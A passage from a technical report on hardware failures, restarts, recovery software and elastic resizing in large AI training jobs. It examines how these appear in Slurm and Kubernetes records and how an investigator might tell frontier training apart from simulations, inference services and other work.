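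The formula also makes the invented example of job 730412 look unrealistic. Its second attempt ran for seven days on 2,048 nodes, in which time we would expect about 34 failures at the lower rate and 93 at the higher one. If failures arrive at random, the chance of even one day without a failure is $e^{-Nr}$, which is less than 1 percent at the lower rate. A real record like this would suggest that the nodes were far more reliable than Meta's, or that the training program was recovering from failures without ending its Slurm job.

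Neither assumption behind the formula is quite true. The failure rate on Meta's larger cluster varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per thousand node-days within a year, as engineers fixed some problems and new ones appeared. Some apparent increases came from new health checks that detected faults earlier checks didn't cover. Failures also cluster on particular machines. Kokolis and colleagues identified 24 "lemon" nodes, 1.2 percent of the larger cluster, that kept causing failures without triggering the usual repairs. Finding and removing such nodes cut the failure rate of jobs with at least 512 GPUs from 14 to 4 percent. An average rate is therefore good enough for planning, but not for predicting whether a particular job will fail next week.

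### Published failure logs

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes two months of training on 992 A100 GPUs. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. The team also took more than 100 nodes out of service, and from the difference between the two counts they estimated another 70 or more automatic restarts. That makes at least 105 restarts, or about one every 14 hours. At the failure rate of Meta's larger research cluster, the formula gives about 30 hours between failures for a job of this size, so OPT's hardware failed roughly twice as often.

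The Llama 3 log lists 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned and 419 were unplanned. Meta traced 148 of the unplanned ones to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned maintenance 32. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automation handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant work by staff. For a job on 2,048 nodes, the formula predicts about 260 to 720 failures at the two research-cluster rates, so 419 is within the expected range.

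*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers a whole platform rather than a single run. It reports about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 language model training jobs over three months, or about one for every 14 jobs. About 72 percent were failures with a clear error message, most often from the GPU software. Another 10 percent were hangs, in which a job stops making progress without reporting an error. In 9,582 incidents (17.3 percent), engineers stopped the job to change its code or data.

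Wan and colleagues also followed one job on 1,000 GPUs for ten days, during which the team started it 28 times. At the research-cluster rates, 125 nodes would fail three to eight times in ten days, and even at OPT's rate they would fail only about 18 times. Software faults and engineers adjusting the training probably caused the other restarts, and the ByteDance team mentions such adjustments as one cause.

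Three newer logs have appeared in 2026. In one of them, Salpekar and colleagues report 678 interruptions of a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job averaged 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day, or about one every 2.6 hours if each server held eight GPUs. The Llama 3 training run stopped almost as often on half as many GPUs. Faulty GPU processors were the main cause in the Llama 3 log but caused only 7.4 percent of interruptions in the newer job, after Meta had worked on the problem and become quicker to isolate bad chips. GPU memory became the leading cause.

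Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on the 63 nodes of newer NVIDIA B200 GPUs used for Solar Open. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 6,144 GB300s, a later NVIDIA chip. The run took 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes, and the job recovered from interruptions 103 times. Several power failures took down the entire fleet at once, whereas the formula assumes that failures are independent.

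The GB300 servers hold four GPUs each, so the last column of this table counts every eight GPUs as one node:

| Run | GPUs | Days | Interruptions counted | Mean time between them | Interruptions per 1,000 node-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (Zhang and colleagues) | 992 | About 60 | At least 105 | At most 14 hours | At least 14 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 16,384 | 54 | 419 | 3.1 hours | 3.8 |
| Recurring job (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 32,000 | About 74, from the rate | 678 | 2.6 hours | 2.3 |
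| Solar Open (Lablup) | 504 | 55 | 17 | 78 hours | 4.9 |
| Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | 6,144 | 20.2 | 103 | 4.7 hours | 6.6 |

The figures vary partly because each team counted different things. The OPT figure covers only hardware failures, while the Beam figure includes software problems such as login credentials that expired during the run. The Solar Open figure includes machines that had only slowed down. Still, newer chips have not made interruptions rare. Per GPU, Beam stopped about as often as jobs on Meta's older A100 cluster.

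The table also casts some doubt on the 18 minutes between failures that Salpekar and colleagues give for 100,000 GPUs. At their own rate of 2.3, a job on 12,500 eight-GPU servers would fail about every 50 minutes. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, by the research institute Epoch AI, scales up the Llama 3 rate to get 30 minutes. A failure every 18 minutes corresponds to a rate of 6.4, close to that of Meta's larger research cluster. Epoch AI notes that hardware usually fails more often during a break-in period, so a newly built cluster might have more failures than an established one.

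### Final states and a requeue loop

Few of these interruptions are easy to recognise from a job's final state. On Meta's larger research cluster, Kokolis and colleagues found the following distribution:

| Final state | Share of jobs |
|---|---|
| COMPLETED | 60% |
| FAILED | 24% |
| PREEMPTED | 10% |
| REQUEUED | 2% |
| TIMEOUT | 0.6% |
| NODE_FAIL | 0.1% |
| OUT_OF_MEMORY | 0.1% |

Cancelled jobs presumably make up most of the remaining 3 percent. FAILED was 240 times as common as NODE_FAIL, and the great majority of these jobs were small, so many of the failures were probably programming mistakes.

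Hardware failures affected only 0.2 percent of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7 percent of the GPU time. This fits the formula, because large jobs are rare, use a lot of GPU time and are the most likely to include a broken node. Jobs with checkpoints lose only their most recent work, so the 18.7 percent is not a measure of wasted time. The scheduler marked about half of the affected jobs NODE_FAIL. The researchers identified the rest by matching the end of a job with a health-check alarm, which can't be done from the scheduler's records alone.

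Even engineers with full access to a system can struggle to find the cause of a failure. Wan and colleagues examined 92 incidents from one month of jobs that each used more than 2,000 GPUs. All had one of three symptoms: a hang, an invalid memory access, or a NaN (not-a-number) result. Infrastructure was at fault in 45 cases and the user's code in 47, and each symptom could come from either.

A high restart count may also come from one persistent fault. Kokolis and colleagues describe a 1,024-GPU job that was requeued 35 times after ending as NODE_FAIL. At the cluster's average failure rate, 35 independent failures would have taken about six weeks. Slurm stopped 548 lower-priority jobs, which used more than 7,000 GPUs in total, to make room for it. An investigator would find up to 36 attempts under one job number and hundreds of PREEMPTED entries among other people's jobs. These records would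 be conspicuous even though the job was far too small to be a frontier run.

Lablup's automatic retries show the same problem on a smaller scale, as only 4 of the 12 retry chains mentioned earlier ended in success. Restarting helps when the fault was temporary or the scheduler avoids the broken node, but not when the program would crash in the same place again.

### Computing time lost to failures

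Restart counts are more useful for estimating how much training a job got done. Epoch AI divides the lost time into two parts. If the program saves a checkpoint every $t$ hours and each save holds up training for $c$ hours, saving takes up a fraction $c/t$ of the time. Failures arrive at a rate of $Nr$, now measured per hour, and each destroys $t/2$ hours of work on average. The total fraction lost is

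$$L(t) = \frac{c}{t} + \frac{N r t}{2},$$

which is smallest when

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{N r}} .$$

A job running on 2,048 nodes with the failure rate of Meta's larger research cluster would lose 30 percent of its time if each save paused training for five minutes, even at the best interval between saves, which is about 33 minutes. If each save paused training for only ten seconds, the best interval would fall to six minutes and the loss to under 6 percent. Two jobs with identical scheduler records could therefore differ by a quarter in how much training they completed.

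This simple model leaves out the time needed to restart. In Beam's pretraining, the median interruption lasted 9.7 minutes from the failure to the first new training step. The job then took another 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of its normal speed. In 19 cases, it crashed again before it fully recovered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* estimates that a typical restart lost roughly an hour, so 103 restarts would have taken up about a fifth of the 21.9 days. An investigator who knew the number of restarts could lower an estimate of useful computation, but would need the developer's figures to know whether each restart lost an hour or five minutes.

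### Failures on scientific supercomputers

Supercomputers failed often long before large language models existed. *Characterizing Faults, Errors & Failures in Extreme-Scale Computing Systems* (Engelmann, 2018) presents data from five machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Titan, which had 18,688 nodes, failed every 14.5 hours on average. Eos, a much smaller machine, failed every 189 hours, but it would have failed every 7.5 hours with as many nodes as Titan.

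Titan's failure rate works out at 0.09 per thousand node-days, and the rates on Meta's research clusters were 26 and 73 times as high. Part of the difference is that a Titan node had one GPU instead of eight. Per GPU, Meta's rates were between three and nine times Titan's, though the two studies counted failures differently. Trinity, a machine at Los Alamos without GPUs, had a failure rate similar to Titan's. In 2018, a team from Sandia National Laboratories ran a single program on about 19,000 of Trinity's nodes over three days and had six hardware failures, or one every 12 hours at best.

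Frequent restarts do not reliably indicate AI training. A job on 2,048 nodes as reliable as Titan's would have run for more than five days between failures, compared with about five hours at most on Meta's research clusters. But newer scientific machines are also full of powerful accelerators, and *Aurora (2025)*, a description of Argonne National Laboratory's largest supercomputer, reports failure rates in line with those of recent AI training clusters.

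In *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, Graziani, Lusch and Messer (2026) also observe that the largest scientific jobs now fail after hours instead of days or weeks. Scientists, much like AI developers, save checkpoints and resume from them. Supercomputing centres also tend to limit jobs to 12 or 24 hours, so a long simulation becomes a chain of jobs even if nothing fails. Its records could look a lot like those of a training run on the same machine.

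### What restarts add to the node count

Graziani and colleagues recommend measuring failure rates per node-hour, because a job on 2,000 nodes for one hour runs the same risk as a job on 1,000 nodes for two. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the node-hours, which the scheduler already records. For tightly connected jobs on the same cluster, the number of hardware restarts therefore adds little, and most of what it adds is information about the cluster. The Beam team found that "interruption frequency depended more on the cluster than on our training stack".

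The number of restarts is a poor guide to a job's size. Ten failures in a week would suggest a job of about 570 nodes at the lowest failure rate on Meta's larger research cluster, but about 80 at the highest. Failure rates also vary on other machines. According to Engelmann, the rate on one Oak Ridge machine varied by a factor of four during normal operation, and Titan's by a factor of 2.5. Oak Ridge National Laboratory warns that, because of such variation, an average over a machine's lifetime is a poor measure of its reliability.

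*How Do ML Jobs Fail in Datacenters? (2023)* covers more than two million jobs on a Dutch scientific cluster during 2022. It finds that machine learning jobs failed at a higher rate than other jobs and wasted much more processor time when they did. This difference could help sort jobs on a mixed cluster by type. It is much less useful for the largest runs, because hardware breaks so often at that scale that almost any job will fail.

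Which nodes stop together may be more informative than how many failures occur. In the earlier example of an inference service, one broken node takes down one of the 512 copies of the model, and the other 511 keep answering requests. In ordinary synchronous training, the same fault stops all 2,048 nodes. Suppose a developer claimed to be running 64 unrelated experiments on 32 nodes each, but all 64 repeatedly stopped within the same minute and resumed together. The investigator would have good reason to suspect a single large job, unless power cuts or maintenance explained the pattern. That job could still be a large simulation rather than training, because the nodes in a large simulation also depend on one another.

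An investigator who expects frequent full restarts could fail to recognise some jobs as training, such as Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam. That job used about 10,500 GPUs for roughly four weeks and had 99 recorded failures. Around 80 percent of the machines were generating the model's attempts at tasks, and the company could replace those without restarting the whole job. Only about 16 percent of the failures hit the part that was updating the model and forced a full restart, so there were about 16 full restarts, or one every 42 hours. At the rate seen in Beam's pretraining, a fully synchronous job with that many GPUs would have stopped about every three hours.

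### Deliberate restarts

People also stop healthy training jobs on purpose. The number of nodes does not determine how often they do this, so deliberate restarts are a more promising sign that a job is training than hardware failures are.

Wan and colleagues explain why such restarts are common in long runs. Settings that work well in small tests are often inefficient on thousands of GPUs, so engineers measure the real job, improve the code and start it again. In the job that started 28 times, the chips' efficiency rose over the ten days as the team made such changes. Sometimes the team went back several steps and repeated them to check that the new code produced exactly the same results. Moving to another stage of training can also require different data, new code or more machines.

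The people running a job also make changes because of how the model is learning, even when the hardware is working. When the error rate in OPT's training started rising, Zhang and colleagues went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with smaller adjustments to the model's parameters. They also tried a different training algorithm, but progress soon stalled, so they switched back.

In Slurm, a deliberate restart might look like the break before `run7-c` in the invented example, where a cancelled job with no failed node was followed within hours by another of the same size. Timing could also help identify deliberate restarts, because hardware fails at night and at weekends too, while engineers probably make most planned changes during working hours. None of this proves that the job was training a model, since scientists also stop simulations to correct mistakes. Counts of similar restarts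 in scientific computing would show how distinctive the pattern is.

The published logs differ greatly in how many deliberate restarts they contain. Deliberate restarts made up 17.3 percent of ByteDance's incidents. In the Llama 3 log, they made up at most 10 percent of interruptions, because the 47 planned interruptions include routine firmware updates as well as changes to settings and data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes 103 recoveries but only one planned relaunch in three weeks, for the final fifth of the training steps. The team had prepared a fixed version of the code before the run and saved most of its improvements for that relaunch, which raised the share of time spent on useful training from 73 to 92 percent.

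Developers can also make changes without a separate restart. ByteDance's engineers often hold back a code change until the next failure, when the job has to restart anyway. The scheduler would then record only a hardware fault, even though the job resumed with different code. If a change does not affect which machines the job uses, the engineers can load it without giving up the allocation, and the scheduler may record no restart.

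## Recovery inside a job and changes of size

A training program can crash and restart while the scheduler's job keeps running. The number of restarts in a scheduler record therefore depends on both how often something fails and the developer's recovery software. Some of this software also lets a job continue with fewer machines, so the job's size can change while it runs.

### New jobs, requeues and in-job restarts

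After a failure, the team can submit a new job, which gets a new number and waits in the queue. Slurm can also requeue the old job, which keeps its number but gets a new record. In an *in-job restart*, the job keeps its allocation while a supervising program on each node stops and relaunches the training processes. The training program loads a checkpoint in all three cases, so the training log looks much the same.

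An in-job restart is easy if only the program has crashed. If a whole node fails, Slurm normally ends the job unless the user has set `--no-kill` and taken responsibility for handling the failure. The job also needs a spare node in its allocation to replace the failed one, like the AuroraGPT job that held 522 nodes and trained on 512.

The 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 pretraining show how much the records could differ. Suppose that the team had used Slurm, handled every interruption in the same way, and had no time limit on its jobs:

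| | New job each time | Same job requeued | In-job restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job numbers | 420 | 1 | 1 |
| Records in the database | 420 | 420 | 1 |
| `Restarts` in the last record | 0 | 419 | 0 |
| Average time per record | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 54 days |

If each restart were a new job, an investigator would have to link records 419 times, and any of those links could be wrong. Requeueing avoids this because all the attempts share a job number, but the plain sacct command would show only the last attempt, or about three hours of the 54-day run if that attempt were of average length. If the run restarted inside one job, its single record would give the full 21.2 million GPU-hours but would not show that anything had failed.

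A seven-day time limit would split the unbroken job into at least eight jobs. The limit would hardly affect the requeued job, because the clock restarts with each attempt and few attempts would last a week. Real runs probably mix the methods. A team might restart crashed programs inside the job, requeue when a node breaks, and submit a new job when it wants to change the settings.

### Faster requeueing

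Slurm waits two minutes by default before it considers a requeued job again (Auble and Wickberg, 2025, *Slurm Community Birds-of-a-Feather SC'25*), so job 730412 in the invented example became eligible to run two minutes after its node failed. During the delay, Slurm can give the job's healthy nodes to another job.

Slurm 25.11, released in November 2025, can avoid this with an *expedited requeue*. According to SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11*, the job can restart immediately, has the highest priority on the system, and keeps other work off its previous nodes. A node failure triggers this requeue. An error in the job's script also triggers it, but only if one of the operator's clean-up scripts fails on a node too. Requiring the clean-up failure helps distinguish broken hardware from programming mistakes.

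*CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026) presents the feature as support for "hero" jobs on unstable nodes. Operators must switch it on, and Jacobsen suggests that they consider limiting who can use it. Each user must also request it with `--requeue=expedite`. Slurm stores this option in `SubmitLine` if the user types it on the command line, but not if the user puts it in the script. When the option is in `SubmitLine`, the record shows that the job's owner expected failures and wanted to lose as little time as possible. SchedMD's test code expects the job to enter a state called EXPEDITING, but the sacct manual doesn't list that state, so it may appear only in the live queue.

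NVIDIA also offers a service that decides when to requeue a Slurm job. According to the *NMC Autonomous Job Recovery User Guide*, the service monitors the training log and measurements from the machines. If the program stops writing to the log, for example, it may have hung, so users should make it write at least one line every two minutes. The service tries to identify the faulty component, marks bad nodes as unavailable, and requeues the job on other nodes.

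Detection takes between 15 seconds and two minutes, and the analysis another 30 to 60 seconds. The whole process usually takes less than five minutes, not counting any wait for free nodes. At five minutes each, 419 recoveries would take about 35 hours, or 2.7 percent of the 54 days. Repeating work done since the last checkpoint would add to that time.

Operators set a maximum number of requeues, which NVIDIA says is typically in the dozens. If the limit were 50, a run with 419 failures would need at least nine job numbers. The service also stops requeuing a job that fails several times in a row without saving a new checkpoint, which should prevent loops like the 35 requeues on Meta's cluster.

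The guide says that requeued jobs have "incremented job IDs", which contradicts Slurm's manual. That statement may be left over from a deprecated recovery mode, also mentioned in the guide, that linked jobs through dependencies. An investigator should check how a particular cluster behaves before counting job IDs.

The service can add useful evidence to the record. On some clusters, a user must put a tag in the job's comment to enrol it, and Slurm keeps the comment if the operator has configured it to. NVIDIA designed and tested the service mainly for training with PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, so the tag suggests that the job is training a model. The training log contains much more information. NVIDIA's sample line gives the step number, the number of training samples processed, the time per step and the arithmetic rate of each GPU (386.7 trillion operations per second).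 With a complete log, an investigator could calculate the amount of training almost directly, though the figures come from the customer's own program.

The service doesn't requeue jobs that a user has cancelled. A restart to change the code would therefore appear as a cancelled job followed by a new one, while a hardware failure would appear as a requeue. Deliberate restarts would be easier to pick out than on a cluster where the team resubmits every job by hand.

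### How ByteRobust keeps a job going

ByteDance's recovery system, ByteRobust, is designed to avoid requeueing altogether. It runs on the company's modified version of Kubernetes. A small program in each Pod supervises the training processes, and a central controller selects the action to take.

Recovery starts with detecting the fault. Wan and colleagues set the supervising programs to check the network every 30 seconds, the GPUs every 10 seconds and the operating system every 2 seconds. Without these checks, the company would discover many faults only when PyTorch's communication software timed out after about ten minutes.

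If an alert clearly identifies a broken machine, the controller removes that machine at once. It waits for a second alert before acting on most network problems, because a connection may recover by itself. If the cause is unclear, it stops the training and tests the machines. If they pass, it restarts the training. If the job still fails, the controller goes back to an earlier version of the code, in case a recent change caused the failure.

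As a last resort, the controller tests for machines that produce wrong results without reporting an error. It divides the machines into groups and runs a reduced version of the training on each group, then divides them differently and repeats the test. In one example with 24 machines, the group that fails the first test contains machines 12 to 15, the group that fails the second contains machines 1, 7, 13 and 19, and only machine 13 is in both.

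Such searches are rare. Across 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs, ByteDance needed the group test for only 1 percent of failures. It resolved 33 percent by removing a machine after an alert, 23 percent by retrying and 9 percent by reverting to earlier code.

#### Removing a whole suspect group

For hangs, ByteRobust instead collects a *stack trace* from each process, which lists the functions the process was in the middle of running. It treats machines with the most common traces as healthy, then looks for a group that contains all the machines with unusual traces. These groups follow how the training program divides the model, so one stuck machine tends to hold up others in its group.

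ByteRobust then removes the entire group. In a job with 9,600 GPUs, the group can have eight machines, and usually only one or two are faulty. ByteDance accepts losing the healthy machines because the rest of the job would otherwise have to wait for a diagnosis. In one case, the system removed six machines, and engineers needed several days of tests to find that two of them had defective GPUs.

#### Standby machines

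Replacements come from a pool of standby machines. ByteRobust has already checked them and installed the necessary software, and they wait in a low-power mode until the job needs them. It chooses the size of the pool from the expected number of failures. If a job has $n$ machines and each fails on a given day with probability $p$, the pool contains the smallest number $k$ for which

$$\Pr(X \le k) \ge 0.99, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n,p).$$

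In ByteDance's tests, this gave two standby machines for a job on 128 machines and four for a job on 1,024. The small pool is enough because ByteRobust refills it as machines leave. The standby machines cut the average recovery time by a factor of up to 10.87.

#### Code updates and backups

ByteRobust can load new code without rebuilding the Pods or looking for other machines. Urgent fixes stop the training immediately, while changes held back for the next failure wait no longer than 24 hours by default. Wan and colleagues compared these updates with requeueing the whole job, measuring the time from the request until training resumed:

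| GPUs | Requeue the whole job | Update in place | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 454 seconds | 46 seconds | 9.9 times |
| 4,096 | 545 seconds | 51 seconds | 10.7 times |
| 8,192 | 635 seconds | 54 seconds | 11.8 times |
| 16,384 | 768 seconds | 65 seconds | 11.8 times |

The speedup depends partly on how slow the alternative was. ByteDance took almost 13 minutes to requeue its largest test job, while NVIDIA says its service usually needs less than five minutes, plus any wait for nodes. The two figures cover different steps, so they do not show which system is faster. ByteDance also ran these tests on L20 GPUs, which are much less powerful than the chips it used for its main training jobs.

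ByteRobust can save a checkpoint after every training step, so a failure loses roughly one step of work instead of half an hour or more. Each machine keeps its part of the checkpoint in its own memory and sends a copy to a machine outside its groups, so the copies survive even if the controller removes an entire suspect group. Saving this often slowed the test jobs by less than 1 percent, because most of the copying took place while the network was otherwise idle.

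#### Results on a three-month job

ByteDance used the system to train a model with more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 GPUs for three months. Training made progress for up to 97 percent of the elapsed time. This figure doesn't measure how efficiently the chips worked during training.

ByteRobust resolved 175 incidents during the job, about one every 12 hours. If the productive share had stayed at 97 percent for the full 90 days, the remaining 3 percent would be 65 hours, or 22 minutes per incident. The true average was probably a little higher, because the productive share fell slightly near the end, when new code for training on longer texts caused several failures.

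ByteRobust replaced one or more machines in 143 of the incidents and changed the code on the same machines in the other 32. The code changes included 20 deliberate updates, which were the restarts most typical of model training. A scheduler that recorded only Pods and machines would have evidence of the replacements but not of the code changes.

ByteRobust saves every code change in a database so that engineers can trace and reproduce it. An investigator with access to that database would have a better history of deliberate restarts than any scheduler could provide. Removing suspect groups of machines can also leave a clue in the scheduler's records. If eight machines repeatedly leave a job together and eight others replace them, the program probably treats each set of eight as a unit. However, group removals happened at most 15 times in the three months, and a large simulation could also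 have groups like these.

### Training with fewer machines

A job that replaces every lost machine stays the same size. An *elastic job* can continue with fewer machines and add others later, which helps when no spare is available or a replacement takes several minutes to start.

An elastic training job usually shrinks by a whole copy of the model. Suppose the 2,048 nodes of job 730412 form 64 groups of 32, each with one copy. When gpu-1377 fails, its group stops, but the other 63 can continue because each has a complete copy. Dropping the failed group removes 1.6 percent of the job's capacity and leaves the rest of the program largely unchanged.

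The program can still use the 31 working nodes in the broken group, but it must divide the model differently among them. Wan and colleagues mention Oobleck, a research system that prepares several such divisions in advance. Another system, Bamboo, has some machines repeat part of their neighbours' work so that training can continue when a machine disappears. Wan and colleagues argue that such methods work only with certain ways of dividing a model.

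#### What happens to the batch

Losing a group also affects the *batch*, the set of training samples that the job processes in one step. If group $i$ processes $n_i$ samples and $A$ is the set of groups still working, the correct average gradient is

$$\bar{g} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} n_i g_i}{\sum_{i \in A} n_i}.$$

Suppose a step normally uses 2,048 samples, or 32 per group. If the 63 remaining groups process 32 each, the batch falls to 2,016 samples and the step takes the same time as before. The gradient becomes slightly noisier because it averages fewer samples. The team may want to make smaller adjustments to the model to compensate, though a batch that is 1.6 percent smaller for a few minutes should hardly matter.

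The team can instead keep the batch at 2,048 samples by giving 33 to some groups and 32 to the others. The groups with 32 must wait for those with 33, so the step takes about 3 percent longer. Keeping the batch size fixed stays closer to the original training plan, but it works only if the larger share fits in the accelerators' memory.

#### How nodes rejoin

A repaired group can't resume from the checkpoint it was using when it failed, because the other groups have since trained the model further. It has to get the current parameters and training statistics, either from a healthy group or from a new checkpoint that all the groups load. It can then contribute to the next average.

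PyTorch's standard launcher, torchrun, uses the simpler approach of restarting every training process. The user can specify a minimum and maximum number of nodes. When a process fails or a node joins, the launcher stops all the processes, makes a new list of participating nodes, and starts the processes again. The training program then loads a checkpoint. Because the launcher keeps running, Slurm may not record a restart. On Kubernetes, the torchrun command may appear in the Job's description, where a range such as 2,016 to 2,048 nodes would show that the job could change size.

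Newer systems, such as the one Salpekar and colleagues built at Meta, let the healthy groups continue without restarting. On about 100,000 GPUs, Meta's system cut the time lost to each failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on training from 44 to 80 percent.

Google used elastic training for Gemini 2.5. The model's 2025 technical report describes training across several groups of 8,960 TPUs, with hardware interruptions several times an hour. When part of the hardware failed, the job lost tens of seconds reconfiguring, compared with at least ten minutes if it had waited for replacement machines. It then ran at about 97 percent of its normal speed until the failed part returned.

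Companies that rent machines can also use elasticity to fill idle capacity. In December 2025, Amazon added elastic training to its SageMaker HyperPod service, which allows a job to expand when accelerators are free and shrink when a more important job needs them. The job's size would depend partly on what other customers or teams were doing, so a change in size would not necessarily indicate a fault or a new stage of training.

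### Size changes in Slurm and Kubernetes

An elastic training program can lose a group of nodes without the scheduler recording it. If job 730412 keeps all 2,048 nodes while only 2,016 are training, Slurm still counts every node. Half an hour with one group offline would add 128 GPU-hours to the total from GPUs that weren't training. The error from one such failure is tiny, and an upper bound on the job's computation would still be correct.

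According to SchedMD, a user can give back some of a running job's nodes but can't request more for it. Each time the job shrinks, Slurm records the new size and starts a new accounting record, as though the user had resubmitted the job and restarted it at the smaller size. An investigator could therefore mistake a resize for a restart even if the training never stopped.

SchedMD's identifiers make it possible to tell the two apart:

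| | Requeue | Resize |
|---|---|---|
| `JobID` | Same | Same |
| `SLUID` | New | New |
| `OriginalSLUID` | New | Same |
| Does plain sacct show the earlier record? | No | Yes, with the state RESIZING |

Resizing makes the total more accurate, because each record covers only the period in which the job had that number of nodes. But shrinking alone cannot keep a large run going for long. Suppose that job 730412 failed as often as the Llama 3 run and permanently gave up one of its 64 groups each time. Even with failures becoming less frequent as the job shrank, it would lose half its groups in about six days. The team would then have to submit or requeue a full-sized job, so the records of a long elastic run on Slurm would probably contain both resizes and restarts.

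Kubernetes is more flexible. Version 1.37 lets users and controllers change a gang's `minCount` without interrupting Pods that are already running. The owner of job 730412 could lower it from 2,048 to 2,016 so the job could restart with one group missing. Most of the Job's other scheduling settings remain fixed.

This flexibility makes the stored objects less reliable as a history. After the change, the Job contains only the new minimum, and an investigator would need the audit log to find the old one. The minimum also doesn't show the job's actual size, because users can change `parallelism` separately.

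*KEP-5547*, a Kubernetes design document, describes a plan for version 1.38 to delete a Job's PodGroup when a user pauses the Job and create another when it resumes. This frees resources that the paused Job no longer needs, but the new PodGroup will not include the original group's start time. Unless the operator has saved the audit log, a job that has run for two months with one pause could look as though it started after the pause.

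How long a size change lasts may help to explain it. A group that disappears for ten minutes has probably suffered a fault, while a lasting change may mark a new stage of training. Wan and colleagues describe a typical schedule in which ByteDance starts with a small trial, expands to full scale, and later adds machines as the model trains on longer texts. A record that combined all these stages under one job number would be very useful for adding up a model's computation, but readers would have to account for large changes in size.

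### Whether training comes to resemble a steady service

Better recovery makes a training job look more like an online service in the scheduler's records, because both can occupy thousands of accelerators for months while individual machines are added and removed. An investigator might therefore mistake the three-month ByteDance job for a service.

If a job on 2,048 nodes has no recorded interruption for a week, it probably has software that can survive the loss of a node. The record doesn't show whether that software is restarting a training program inside the job or is an inference service sending requests to its remaining copies.

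The resemblance is weaker in the provider's measurements of power and network traffic. ByteRobust still stops the whole training program after most failures, even if it needs only about a minute to resume. Google's elastic training also paused for tens of seconds. In an inference service, the unaffected copies do not need to pause. Readings every few seconds could reveal thousands of accelerators stopping together, but readings every few minutes might miss the pause.

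Better recovery inside a job mostly makes computation easier to estimate. An investigator can calculate GPU-hours from one long record without having to guess which of several hundred jobs belong together. Losing less time to failures also narrows the gap between the hours a job reserved and the hours it spent training. However, the job becomes harder to identify as training, because the scheduler no longer records the restarts that might have revealed it. Developers have good reason to improve recovery even if they aren't trying to hide anything, since every minute that 16,384 GPUs stand idle wastes 273 GPU-hours.

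## Telling training apart from other work by its records

A long job without recorded interruptions is an ambiguous sign of frontier training. So are a simultaneous start on all nodes, frequent restarts and work continued through chains of jobs, because large simulations can show them too. An investigator who finds one of these patterns needs to know how often other kinds of work produce it.

### How distinctive a pattern is

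The value of a pattern in the records depends on three numbers: how often frontier training shows it, how often other work shows it, and how common each kind of work is. Let $T$ mean that a large allocation is for frontier training, $\bar{T}$ that it is for something else, and $S$ that its records show the pattern. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(T \mid S)}{\Pr(\bar{T} \mid S)} = \frac{\Pr(T)}{\Pr(\bar{T})} \times \frac{\Pr(S \mid T)}{\Pr(S \mid \bar{T})} .$$

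The left side is the odds that an allocation with the pattern is frontier training, and $\Pr(T)/\Pr(\bar{T})$ is the odds before anyone looked for the pattern. The remaining fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. A pattern is distinctive if this ratio is far above 1.

Suppose that one large allocation in 100 is for frontier training, and that all frontier runs and half of the other allocations restart often. Frequent restarts then have a likelihood ratio of 2, so they raise the chance that an allocation is for frontier training from 1 percent to only 2 percent. A pattern found in 90 percent of frontier runs and 1 percent of other allocations would have a ratio of 90 and raise the chance to 48 percent, so an investigator who relied on that pattern alone would still be wrong slightly more often than right.

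Published data allow a rough estimate of how well run time distinguishes machine learning in general from other work. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) analyses ten months of Slurm records from SURF Lisa, a Dutch national cluster with 338 nodes. Among completed jobs, 28 percent of machine learning jobs ran for more than an hour, compared with 9 percent of other jobs, a likelihood ratio of about 3. But users submitted an average of 618 machine learning jobs a day and 4,522 others. If completed jobs had the same mix, only about 29 percent of those that ran for more than an hour were machine learning.

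In this study, Chu and colleagues counted jobs as machine learning if they ran on GPU nodes, regardless of their name or length. Logs of the software libraries that jobs used supported this label for over 90 percent of them. This method would not work on a cluster where every node has GPUs. The ratio of 3 also can't be applied to frontier runs, because 99.6 percent of the machine learning jobs used a single node. Comparable figures for jobs on thousands of nodes do not seem to be public.

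An investigator can multiply the ratios of several patterns only if the patterns occur independently within each kind of work. Node counts and restart counts are not independent, because jobs on more nodes fail more often. Multiplying their ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

The ratios can also go out of date. On the Dutch cluster, machine learning jobs failed mostly between 8 am and 5 pm, presumably because people were at work submitting them. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) describes a Harvard cluster where 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs between 7 July and 1 August 2026. AI coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's behalf, submitted a substantial share of them. Agents and people share accounts, so the researchers had to infer which of them submitted each job. Where agents work through the night, a restart during office hours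 will be a weaker sign that a person did it on purpose.

### Four kinds of work that resemble frontier training

The following table compares ordinary frontier pretraining with four kinds of work that an investigator could mistake for it. The entries are typical patterns, and individual jobs can differ.

| Work | Size | Duration | Restarts | Resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pretraining | Thousands of nodes that depend on one another | Weeks or months, often over many jobs | Frequent, usually on all nodes together | Mostly between stages, or by whole groups of nodes |
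| Climate or physics simulation | Up to thousands of nodes that depend on one another | Hours to weeks, often over many jobs | Frequent at the largest sizes, on all nodes together | Usually none |
| Large inference service | Many independent copies, each on one or a few nodes | No planned end | One copy at a time | Follows customers' demand |
| Reinforcement learning | Thousands of nodes, some generating and some training | Weeks | Frequent, but many affect only some nodes | The generating part can change size |
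| Many medium experiments | Many separate jobs with tens of nodes each | Hours to weeks, overlapping | Each job separately | The total changes as jobs start and end |

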